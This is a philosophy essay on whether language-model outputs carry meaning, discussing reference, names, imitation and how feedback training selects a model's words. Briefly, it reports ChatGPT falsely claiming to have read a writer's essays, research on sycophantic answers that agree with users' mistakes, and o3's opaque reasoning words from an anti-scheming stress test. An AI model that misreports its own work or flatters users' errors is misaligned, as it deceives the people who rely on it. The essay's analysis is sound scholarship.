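If a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" with no surrounding text, its use of "bat" may derive partly from both lineages, and there may be no fact about which one it belongs to. "There is something in the boot" raises the same problem for a model trained on both British and Canadian English. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many communities and that their words may be less definite as a result. Green is equally relaxed about such cases, since people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it. Their view seems reasonable as long as most outputs come with enough context, as they usually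 do in a conversation.

### "This" and "I"

Some words, such as "she", are meant to refer to different things on different occasions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The natural reading is that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if we know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, we will take "she" to be Sita. They argue that when a human says these sentences, the speaker's intention determines who "she" refers to. If a model produced them, they think there would be no fact about who was wearing the glasses, and so the output would express no claim.

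The history of "she" doesn't determine whom the word refers to here, because people have used it for billions of different women and girls. A speaker or a model copies a rule, roughly that "she" refers to some female whom the context makes prominent. If the model has just written a paragraph about Sita's poor eyesight, she is the obvious choice. Without such context, the sentence may be indefinite, but "red" and "glasses" would still have their usual content, just as "Eat!" had its own content before Henry worked out what Julia wanted.

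"Tall" works in a similar way. A 130-centimetre boy is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a model's "tall" might get its standard of comparison from a user's question. Green thinks readers can often supply what is missing. "The metal is not warm enough" could be about a plate of food or a piece of ironwork, and the person who asked knows which. On this view, the model's words have their conventional content, and the conversation and the reader supply much of the remaining content.

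"This" and "that" often refer to something both people can see. As Green notes, a text-only model can't use them that way. If it writes "This is red" and the conversation contains nothing for "this" to refer to, the word refers to nothing. More often, the conversation does contain something. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that she should send "those pieces" and that it would help her choose between them. The phrase clearly refers to her essays, and if she had asked about paintings, ChatGPT would presumably have written "those paintings".

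"I" is the most difficult of these words. By convention it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Tracing a causal chain back through the training text would give the wrong referent, because that text contains "I" from millions of people and the model isn't referring to any of them. If the model has copied the convention, its "I" refers to whatever produces its output. That could be the network, which may be producing text for thousands of users at once, or the program running a single conversation. It could also be the assistant character that developers trained the model to play.

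When Guinzburg grew suspicious and asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her essays, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had quoted lines she never wrote, and Stone and Stojnić report that it hadn't retrieved any of her texts. The answer was false whether "I" refers to the network, the program running the conversation, or the assistant, if that is something separate, because none of them had read the essays.

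## Whether a model uses words or imitates their use

ChatGPT told Guinzburg what a helpful reader would have told her, although it had read nothing. Cases like this lead people to say that a language model only imitates language, but a word can keep its content in some forms of imitation.

### Accidents, mimics and recitations

The ant's trail resembles writing by accident, but hoverflies resemble wasps because the resemblance protects them from birds. Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black stripes but no sting, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps avoid these flies too. The stripes have a function in Millikan's sense, because earlier flies with such stripes survived to breed when birds avoided them. But no process copied the pattern from wasps. If every wasp in a meadow turned blue overnight, the next generation of hoverflies would still be yellow and black. Over a very long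 time, birds might learn to avoid blue insects, and blue flies might then do better, but only if chance mutations produced some.

A wasp's stripes work as a warning because birds that heed them don't get stung. A hoverfly has similar stripes but no sting, so birds gain nothing by avoiding it, and the fly benefits from a signal it does nothing to maintain. A liar also benefits from a signal that she does nothing to maintain, but she uses the same words as honest speakers, whereas the fly's stripes only look like the wasp's.

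A singer who performs an Italian aria without knowing Italian has copied every word from the score, and the words still mean what they mean in Italian. Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?* that actors, priests and officials regularly say things whose meaning depends on a social practice rather than on their private intentions. Unlike an ordinary speaker, the singer is reciting, so only the score determines what she sings. If the aria includes the Italian for "it is night", she will sing it even at two in the afternoon. Someone who tells a friend that it is night would normally have said something else if it had been day.

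A model's words come from people's words, as the singer's do, so text training is unlike the ant's walk or the hoverfly's evolution. (Feedback training, which favours whatever outputs people rate highly, is more like the hoverfly's evolution.) It is harder to say whether the model only recites its words.

### The octopus and the parrot

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020) makes the best-known case for calling models imitators. It defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The paper distinguishes this kind of meaning from conventional meaning. It argues that a system trained only on form, the visible or audible side of language, can learn neither, because the training text doesn't include what the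 words connect to.

They illustrate the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus replies, "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

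Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The octopus may have failed because it had too little text: it had seen only two islanders' messages, while a model trains on text by thousands of people who have written about bears and sticks. If Bender and Koller reply that good advice doesn't prove understanding, then the octopus's bad advice is not much evidence that it lacks understanding.

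The reply about the catapult is a better test of whether the words have content. Bender and Koller say that A alone gives it meaning, by building "the conventional meaning English associates with O's utterances", where O is the octopus. But if English associates a meaning with the reply, A doesn't have to invent one. The octopus copied "great job" from B, who had copied it from other English speakers. A can be wrong about whether anyone admires her catapult and still be right about what the words mean. Someone who thinks that words need a speaker's intention to have content will disagree, but the octopus example adds no support for that requirement.

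A second thought experiment shows the difference between learning a meaning and producing something that has one. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model never sees what any program does when it runs. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and one can reasonably ask whether the model could learn such functions from code alone. But if the model wrote a program that adds two numbers, the program would add two numbers on anyone's computer. Readers likewise respond to English sentences in established ways, even though the sentences don't run on computers.

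Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the charge its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and they describe a language model as stitching together pieces of its training text by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They say readers don't notice because we automatically picture who wrote a text, what they know and what they want us to think, even if nobody wrote it. Since a model has no thoughts to share, they argue, our sense of having understood its implicit meaning is an illusion.

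This argument is convincing for speaker's meaning, which is what writers convey beyond their words. If a friend's only comment on a restaurant is that it has lovely curtains, you can conclude that she didn't enjoy the food, because she chose to mention only the curtains. If a model with no intentions writes the same comment, there may be nothing to infer beyond the words, but the word "curtains" could still be about curtains.

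One of the paper's own examples supports this distinction. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Bender, Gebru and colleagues rightly use the case to warn against treating a machine's output as a person's message. Nobody had intended to tell anyone to attack, but the Hebrew words did mean "attack them". Otherwise we couldn't explain why the translation was wrong or why the police reacted as they did.

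Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* offers a different version of the mimicry view. He argues that a model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. Talking to a chatbot is therefore taking part in a fiction, though the fiction can become real when a person adopts the text. This describes drafts well. If you ask a chatbot for a letter to your landlord about the rent, then sign and send it, the letter becomes yours. But you can send it without rewriting it only because "rent" already meant rent in the draft, so your signature changes only who is making the complaint.

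### When a word's function explains why it appears

Philosophers who ask whether models mean anything have often started from theories of mental content, which explain how a belief or a perception can be about something. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks theories of language are a better starting point, since models impress us by how they use language. One of the theories he applies is Millikan's. On his reading, a token of a word is meaningful if the word's stabilizing function helps explain why the token appeared on that occasion. The function doesn't help explain the ant's tokens, but he argues that it does help explain a model's, because the training text records people using words for what the words do, and training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to choose them.

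Some evidence suggests that these factors include more than which words tend to appear near each other. Grindrod notes that researchers trained a small network on plain text and found that it gives each word a list of numbers. The lists for "king" and "queen" differ in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman", although nothing in the text labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Other researchers trained simple programs to identify grammatical classes and relations from the numbers inside BERT, an early transformer.

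Grindrod contrasts language models with a bigram program, which chooses each word by looking only at the word before it. If the last word is v, the probability that the next word is w is

P(w | v) = (number of times w follows v in the text) / (number of times v occurs)

He thinks that such a program analyses the text too superficially for a word's function to explain why the program produces it.

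However, the program's counts also come from people who were using words for their functions. If "hot" often follows "is", that is because people often have reason to tell each other that something is hot, and hearers have found it useful to believe them. The function of "hot" therefore helps explain the counts, which explain why the program produces "hot" again. If English speakers had swapped "hot" and "cold", the bigram program would have swapped them too. The program therefore meets Grindrod's condition, taken literally, although he wanted to exclude it.

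The bigram program does lack something, as a simple example shows. Suppose half the passages in a text are about stoves and half are about freezers. In stove passages people complete "It is" with "hot" nine times in ten and with "cold" otherwise, and in freezer passages it is the other way round. The table compares three programs that learn from this text. The second sees the last five words, which include "stove" or "freezer" half the time. The last column uses Skyrms's measure of information, with the subject of the passage as the state:

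| What the program takes into account | Chance of "hot" in a stove passage | Chance of "hot" in a freezer passage | Bits that "hot" carries about stoves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Last five words | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Whole passage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

The bigram program writes "hot" as often about freezers as about stoves. The function of "hot" explains why the program often writes the word after "is", but not why it writes "hot" instead of "cold" in a particular passage. The word's function explains much more about the third program's choice, because that program responds to the same feature of the passage that led people to choose the word.

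The table shows no point where imitation turns into use. Many circumstances affect which word a person chooses, and the programs differ in how many of these also affect their own choices. This is a difference of degree, though in practice a very large one, since current models can respond to thousands of words of context. People vary in this way too. Someone who says "How's it going?" to everyone she passes in a corridor is responding to much less than a doctor who asks a patient the same question.

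Grindrod could accept this and say that only a full enough explanation counts. He already grants that a word's function explains a model's output differently from a person's, through a massive analysis of past usage. But a word's content doesn't seem to vary with how full the explanation is. When the singer sings "notte", the word still fully means night, even though she would have sung it at noon. Grindrod's test is therefore more useful for judging how far a system uses its words rather than recites them. A word seems to have its content as long as the system copied it from people for whom it had that content.

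### Training on a language that is about nothing

Grindrod also imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words have never stood for anything. The model would probably become very good at predicting the next word, and could produce new text that fitted the same patterns. He concludes that text training alone doesn't give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because a model could succeed at the training task just as well if the text weren't about the world.

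This seems right about internal states, but it doesn't follow that the words an English-trained model produces lack content. The imaginary model's output would have no content because the words it copied had none. So text training may well pass on content that the text already has, even though it doesn't create any.

The same case creates a difficulty for Grindrod's contrast with the bigram program. A large model trained on the empty language would also learn hidden factors, such as classes of words that behave alike, and its output would also depend on long passages. But the words have no functions, so no word's function could explain the output. Sophisticated analysis of a text therefore isn't enough to connect words with functions. People must have written the text for reasons that involve those functions, and this is as true of the text behind the bigram program's counts as of a large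 model's training text.

An empty language also probably couldn't resemble a real one in every way that matters. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, discusses evidence that models of different human languages arrange their words in similar patterns. The patterns are close enough for researchers to match many words across two languages, such as "dog" and "Hund", without a dictionary. Presumably this works because English and German speakers write about the same world, in which dogs have much the same relation to cats, leads and bones. An artificial language about nothing would probably not match English in this way.

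Language models and models trained on images also have similar patterns. This counts against Bender and Koller's claim that form alone contains too little information for a model to learn what words connect to. If the octopus had a large enough record of messages and many unlabelled photographs of the islands, it might work out which objects were coconuts by matching the patterns in the messages to those in the photographs. Søgaard calls a match between representations a weak kind of reference, and he thinks some words, especially names, also need a chain of communication. That seems plausible, since two brothers who live similar lives could occupy nearly the same place in any such pattern.

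### Producers and consumers of names

Grindrod's second argument concerns names and comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who used the example of Madagascar to object to Kripke's chains. The name originally belonged to a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as others did, and so did the people who learned it from him, so on Kripke's account it should still refer to part of the mainland. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues more generally that a term's history doesn't determine what it refers to, and uses this against Mandelkern and Linzen.

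In a later book, *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans described names as belonging to practices. Each practice has a body of information that people associate with the name, some of which may be false. Producers know the bearer directly, so they can recognise the bearer and add new information to the practice. Consumers only take information from it. Peano's students in Turin were producers of his name, because they could pick him out in a corridor and report what he had said that morning. Nobody alive knew Peano, so Luke and everyone else today are consumers, but we can still use his name to refer to him.

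According to Grindrod, language models are consumers too. They store much of the information associated with a name and can rephrase or expand on it when asked. Even some early models could tell that the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" belong to a person, a place and an organisation. But models depend on people to keep names attached to their bearers. The critics are therefore partly right, because models play no role in this important part of language.

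Evans thought that consumers of a name must show an intention to take part in a particular practice, a requirement Grindrod drops. In a sentence that McKinsey quotes, Evans also wrote that the main requirement for understanding someone's use of a name is "that one think of the referent". If models don't think, they can't meet it. Grindrod therefore keeps the structure of Evans's account but not its psychological requirements. This may not matter much for the content of the name itself. An official who reads out six hundred names at a graduation isn't thinking of six hundred people she has met or heard of, but each name still refers to the student who walks onto the stage.

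Consumers can sometimes change a practice. Grindrod's example is an influential historian in the ancient world who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle, which then becomes part of what people associate with the name. He accepts that models with enough influence could do this too. Changing a practice in this way would still be different from producing information about Aristotle, because the historian's claim didn't come from any contact with him.

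It is less clear that models are only consumers when they have cameras, search tools or live data, as many now do. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) reports tests of models that take images as input and learn made-up names for objects during a conversation. The models used the new names most readily for unfamiliar objects and least readily for familiar ones that already had a name. Human learners are similarly reluctant to give a second name to something they can already name. People supplied the names in these tests, but a model that applies such a name to the right object has some of the ability Evans expected of producers to recognise a name's bearer.

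A producer also adds information that other people can use. Suppose a camera in a nesting box sends pictures to a model that can tell a barn owl called Bella from her mate. One night the model writes "Bella has laid a second egg" before anyone else knows. If the volunteers who look after the box rely on such reports, they get new information about Bella from the model, so it would be odd to call the model only a consumer of her name.

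Other tools make less difference. A model that searches the web reads what people have written, so it is still a consumer, though a better-informed one. A model with a live temperature reading from Leeds has information that no person has passed on, but it relies on whoever labelled the feed to connect that information with the name "Leeds".

Contact with the bearer of a name isn't enough to make something a producer. A number-plate camera recognises a car and records when it passed, but nobody thinks the camera takes part in a practice. The model in the nesting box differs from the camera because it can also answer questions about the bearer and correct someone who has mistaken it for another. Grindrod's conclusion that models are only ever consumers fits models that receive nothing but text, but developers can change how models are connected to the world.

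### Derived meaning

A library is full of meaningful text, but nobody thinks the library itself is saying anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, as technologies for passing on what people already know. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this comparison into a view they call bibliotechnism, which combines Gopnik's idea with the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

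If bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's text must derive from text that people wrote. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name she writes has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning. The same name on page 13 of a printed copy has derived meaning, because a causal chain connects it to the name she wrote. Copies would still refer to Shakespeare even if nobody supervised the copying, for example if the page blew into a faulty photocopier and set it off.

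The difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with the simplest case, a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but a coherent sentence would be a fluke, like one formed by wind in sand. The bigram program is only slightly better. If it writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", it chose "plays" because that word often follows "wrote", and "Shakespeare" had no further influence on the choice. Lederman and Mahowald think short phrases from such a program may be meaningful but longer sentences probably aren't.

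They then imagine a program that takes a sentence someone has written and swaps its names for others. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false and possibly new, but it is meaningful because the program has preserved the structure of the original. A new sentence can therefore get its meaning from two sources, the earlier uses of its words and some feature of the training text that holds the words together.

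Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility as that feature. A sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Grammar can't be the feature, because some grammatical sentences make no sense, such as their example "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". As a rough test, they ask what would happen if the training text were different. A model trained on intelligible text nearly always produces intelligible text, but one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. False sentences pass this test as easily as true ones, so a model's factual errors don't count against its sentences having meaning.

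The bigram program and a language model both copy words, but only the language model reliably copies the ways people combine words into sentences that make sense. Sentences are therefore a better place than individual words to draw a line between them. A program that looked at the last ten or twenty words would be an intermediate case, since it would produce some good sentences and some nonsense.

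The term "derived" can be misleading, because nearly everyone gets their words from other people. The biographer took the name "Shakespeare" from others, as Luke took "Peano". Her token counts as basic only because Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that basic meaning is what agents with beliefs, desires and intentions produce. Grindrod notes this stipulation and asks whether something without such states could use words meaningfully in its own right. On both views, a model's words get their content from earlier human use, but the views differ on whether the model is more like a book that contains the words or a speaker who has borrowed them.

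### Names that a model invents

Names that nobody has used before are harder to explain by copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is apparently Robespierre. But no earlier token of "Marion Starlight" referred to him, so the name can't have inherited its reference from one.

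Their second example makes the problem harder. A model could draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and use those names to describe it. Even the things named are new, so nobody could have written about them before.

Human intentions might enter the process in other places, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four. The first is feedback training, but they think models without it could also complete these tasks. The second is the intentions of the people who made the model. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading is about that temperature because the thermometer's makers intended its readings to work that way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a similar view of models. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds an identical model to measure how probable sentences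 are, and it would be strange if only the first team's model could produce the name of a historical figure.

The third possibility is that the user intends the new name to refer to whoever the description fits. They object with a case in which a program generating random prompts happens to produce the request for a new name. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. This intuition isn't very strong. On their own account a random program's sentences aren't meaningful, so nobody would have made a request, and the words the model responded to wouldn't express one.

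They think the fourth possibility, the reader, is the most promising for bibliotechnism. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that the right interpretation of a text is, roughly, the one that would give its interpreter the most knowledge. This explains why windblown writing means nothing, since nobody can learn anything from it. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like "rain". People could learn about the weather from the frog, yet its croak wouldn't be the English word. As with the hoverfly, the frog's sound has its own history, which includes no English speakers, and a theory based only on readers can't account for that difference.

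Lederman and Mahowald themselves suggest giving up the claim that models have no beliefs or intentions. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict anything. But if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict that it will say Lu teaches students and reads French. The easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the model believes what it was told. If models have intentions in this sense, they can introduce names as people do.

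Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence for belief, and on many views even fish have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald regard invented names as some evidence that models have states such as beliefs and intentions, because the names are easy to explain if models have these states and hard to explain otherwise. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the names can be explained without intentions.

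Millikan's account suggests that a new name could get its function from the form of words that introduces it, much as a chameleon's new skin pattern gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. People have long introduced names with forms such as "Let's call him X", which let hearers use a new word for something the speaker has described. A model has copied these forms as it has copied others, so a name it introduces could get its function in the same way.

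We would still need to explain why "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in particular. Evans suggested in 1973 that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. Here that source is Robespierre, by way of the people who wrote about him. If historians had recorded different facts about him, GPT-4's description would probably have been different, whereas different facts about Napoleon would have changed little or nothing. If a model mixed the lives of several revolutionaries equally, there might be no fact about who the name referred to.

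The same applies to the picture. If the model calls a triangle in its drawing "Zib" and then says that Zib has three corners, its statement depends on the drawing, which is in the conversation. If it had drawn a square, it would have said four. In this small domain, even a text-only model has direct access to what it names and can add new information about it, as Evans expected of a producer.

This explanation needs a mechanism that gives new names their functions, and Kripke's followers will say that only a person's intention can do that. A bibliotechnist could avoid the dispute by accepting that most of a model's text has meaning but denying that its invented names refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this option. But suppose the user then asks when Marion Starlight died, and the model answers 1793. Robespierre died in 1794, so the answer seems wrong by a year,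 and it couldn't be wrong about him if the name referred to nobody.

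## How rewards and readers select a model's words

A user who knows that Robespierre died in 1794 may rate the answer about Marion Starlight badly. If the developers use such ratings in feedback training, the model becomes less likely to give similar answers. Text training can't correct a model in this way, because its only standard is what people wrote. Feedback training makes some of the responses the model has already produced more common and others rarer, much as success made one lantern code more common than the other.

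### What feedback training rewards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of reward. In training with human feedback, developers reward outputs that match people's preferences. For tasks with correct answers, such as maths and programming, they can use "verifiable" rewards, which usually come from an automatic check.

Training on human ratings makes a model's outputs depend on what its words mean to the raters. Meaning has no such role in text training, which would produce the same model if the same texts were written in English*, the language that Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagined. But raters who spoke English* would judge the model's responses by their English* meanings, so their ratings would differ and produce a different model.

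Raters differ from ordinary hearers, though. When Ben believed Ann, he took an umbrella and stayed dry. A rater who reads that it is raining in Leeds doesn't take an umbrella, and usually gets the same pay whether the sentence is true or false. She is more like a teacher marking a geography test, who learns nothing from correct answers but whose marks encourage pupils to repeat them. Users who rate answers to questions they needed answered are closer to Ben.

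### Ratings for accuracy

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that feedback training can connect a text-only model to the world. Their argument is mainly about the model's internal states. On their view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process kept it for that reason. A model's states can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were dealing with the world. They can meet the second if raters reward accurate answers, because training then keeps the states that help the model answer accurately. The states can still represent the world if the model makes mistakes, as long as they were selected for carrying this information.

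To show what accuracy adds, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds by the standard of text training, because "Warsaw" is still the most probable next word, but it fails if its task is to name the capital. Text training tends to favour true answers only because they are often the probable ones. Williams argues that feedback training is different because it can select against a false answer for being false.

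Training on raters' rewards might select against answers that raters believe to be false, rather than answers that are false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that text training leads a model's states to represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. In Williams's example, raters who hadn't heard about the move would keep rewarding "Warsaw".

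When Ben stayed dry, the rain explained his success better than Ann's belief about it did. Ratings give the opposite result:

| | Raters believe the answer | Raters disbelieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | High rating | Low rating |
| **The answer is false** | High rating | Low rating |

A response's rating depends on what raters believe, and truth affects it only through those beliefs. People also don't always reward true responses, even when they could check them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one.

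Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that careful raters look things up, so they usually believe an answer because it is true. Developers would also stop using raters whose judgements made their models unreliable. This reply is reasonable, and truth is probably part of the full explanation of why some answers survive. But where raters share a false belief, training rewards the false answer as much as it would a true one, so the conference paper seems closer to the truth about human ratings. Its argument is weaker for programming, since a program passes or fails a test whatever anyone believes about it.

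### Borrowed contact with the world

Florin Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) objects to the comparison with biological selection. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world its signals represent also selects them. Similarly, Cojocariu says, children learn "hot" under pressure from burns as well as from other people's words. A language model is under no such pressure. A rater compares its text with her own beliefs, and her judgement reaches the model as a number. He concludes that the model borrows its connection with the world from the rater.

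Cojocariu illustrates this with a group of settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their own language soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they would die without a suit. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu thinks this would change only once a later model was trained on text the settlers wrote.

That last claim is too strong. The settlers could give the suggestion a bad rating, and feedback training could remove it without any new text from Mars. They could also say in their prompt that they live on Mars. Cojocariu can answer that in both cases the model still depends on people for information about Mars, and he would be right about a text-only model.

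But we should expect words to be borrowed. Luke borrowed "Peano" from people who had borrowed it from others, and few people who talk about uranium have been near it. The Mars example even suggests that the model's words have kept their content. "Step outside for some fresh air" is dangerous advice because "outside" refers to the place beyond the airlock. If the word had no content, the advice would be harmless.

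Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case that helps to separate words from internal states. Two models have the same weights, but one reached them through text training followed by feedback training, and the other reached them through text training alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that any state that owes its content to feedback training in the first model would lack that content in the second.

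Suppose both models write "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". It would be strange if only one of the sentences were about Warsaw. On the copying view, both are, because both models took "Warsaw" and "capital" from human writers during text training. Feedback training may affect whether anything inside a model represents Warsaw, but the word refers to the city either way. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a model whose weights came about by chance, without training, and they deny that its states represent anything. Its words would mean no more than the ants' sentence about Peano, because it copied nothing.

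Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that text training alone can sometimes give a model's states the right function. Their main evidence is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from written game records alone. Its internal states came to encode which squares held whose pieces. When researchers altered a state so that it encoded one of the opponent's pieces as the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So when the network names a square, its choice depends on an internal record of the game that the name is used to describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about ordinary writing because it doesn't follow strict rules as Othello does.

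### How much of training is feedback

Grindrod objected to the argument that feedback training gives a model's words their content. He thought it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" determined whether the words had content. He argued that models were already impressive before feedback training, and that training on text usually takes more computation, time and money.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content has little to do with how impressive a system is, because simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might have none. This seems right, and a marginal step could still introduce a standard of truth, just as a single remark from a botanist can change what counts as a mistake in Putnam's talk about beeches.

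Grindrod's premise has also become less accurate since he published it in 2024. Late that year, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million hours of processor time, with 5,000 of those hours, or about 0.2 per cent, coming after text training. The reinforcement learning and related steps that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 took about 147,000 hours, roughly 5 per cent of V3's total. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek reported a budget for later training that was more than 10 per cent of the budget for text training. xAI indicated that Grok 4, released in July 2025, had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for text training.

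Spending on reinforcement learning has continued to grow. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of this training at $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller. The larger figure is nearly nine times the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1. The score of Xiaomi's larger model on a programming benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the training. In a 2026 blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later training has become increasingly central to what models can do.

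"Marginal" therefore no longer describes training after the text stage well. However, much of the growth has been in automatic rewards for programming and maths, which are given for a working program or a correct number and don't depend on a person reading a sentence and judging it true. The part of the training that Coelho Mollo and Millière originally relied on may still be fairly small.

### Words that raters like

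Ratings also affect word choices that have nothing to do with accuracy. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many readers noticed that chatbots used "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" much more often than people did. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using language models. They found no evidence that model architecture or training text caused models to overuse these words. A comparison of models was consistent with a role for human feedback, but an online experiment was inconclusive because participants seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words.

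In a later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers used Meta's Llama model to find words that feedback training might have made more common. They then imitated the rating procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained some of those words. This is good evidence that ratings contribute to the overuse, but it doesn't show how much of it they cause in any particular commercial model.

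A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, and there is a standard formula for the outcome that strikes the best balance:

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a response, r(y) is its score, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The usual way of turning choices into scores assumes that if raters choose one response over another with probability a, the first response's score minus the second's is ln[a/(1 − a)].

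Suppose that two versions of a sentence differ only in that one has "delves into" and the other "examines", and that before feedback training the model uses "delves into" one time in a hundred. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the formula gives these results:

| How often raters prefer "delves into" | How often the model uses it afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 55% | 7% |
| 60% | 37% |

Real training doesn't reach this ideal outcome, and reward models copy raters' preferences imperfectly. But the example shows how a model could use a phrase far more often than any of its raters would, even if no rater liked it much.

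Raters may prefer "delves into" because it makes an answer sound thorough. If so, the phrase spreads in the model's output for that reason, whereas it lasted in English because people used it to tell hearers about a close investigation. The hoverfly's stripes spread in a similar way, because birds avoided insects that looked like stinging wasps. Unlike the stripes, the phrase is a real copy, which the model took from people during text training. If a model writes that it will delve into the causes of the French Revolution and then gives two sentences on the price of bread, its claim is false, and it can be false only because "delve" has kept its content.

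The scores thus select between words the model already has, just as speakers' preferences may have selected "snuck" over "sneaked". Neither process has to change what a word means.

### Reasoning that nobody has to read

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't require the reasoning to make sense to a reader.

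*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without the usual examples of good responses. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. The model became much better at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable and the results slightly worse.

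Schoen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that OpenAI's o3, in its reasoning, used single words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "illusions" and "watchers" where their ordinary meanings made little sense.

The word "vantage" in such a passage still descends from the English word, since the model learned it from human text. But the only reader that affects the reward is the model itself, which reads its earlier reasoning as it continues. That leaves at least two explanations for the repetition. "Vantage" may help the model in some way, for example by marking a point that it will return to. The word would then be acquiring a new function, as "deer" did, but in a very small community. Or the word may do nothing useful and have become common by accident, because it occurred in reasoning that led to correct answers and training reinforced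 everything in those passages.

One could try to tell these apart by removing or replacing the word and seeing whether the answers got worse. Even if they did, we would need to find a mapping rule before we could say that the word had new content. "Vantage" would have to go with one sort of situation and "watchers" with another, and the model would have to do better when it used them that way. A word that only gave the model more time to compute would have a function but no content, like "Hello!"

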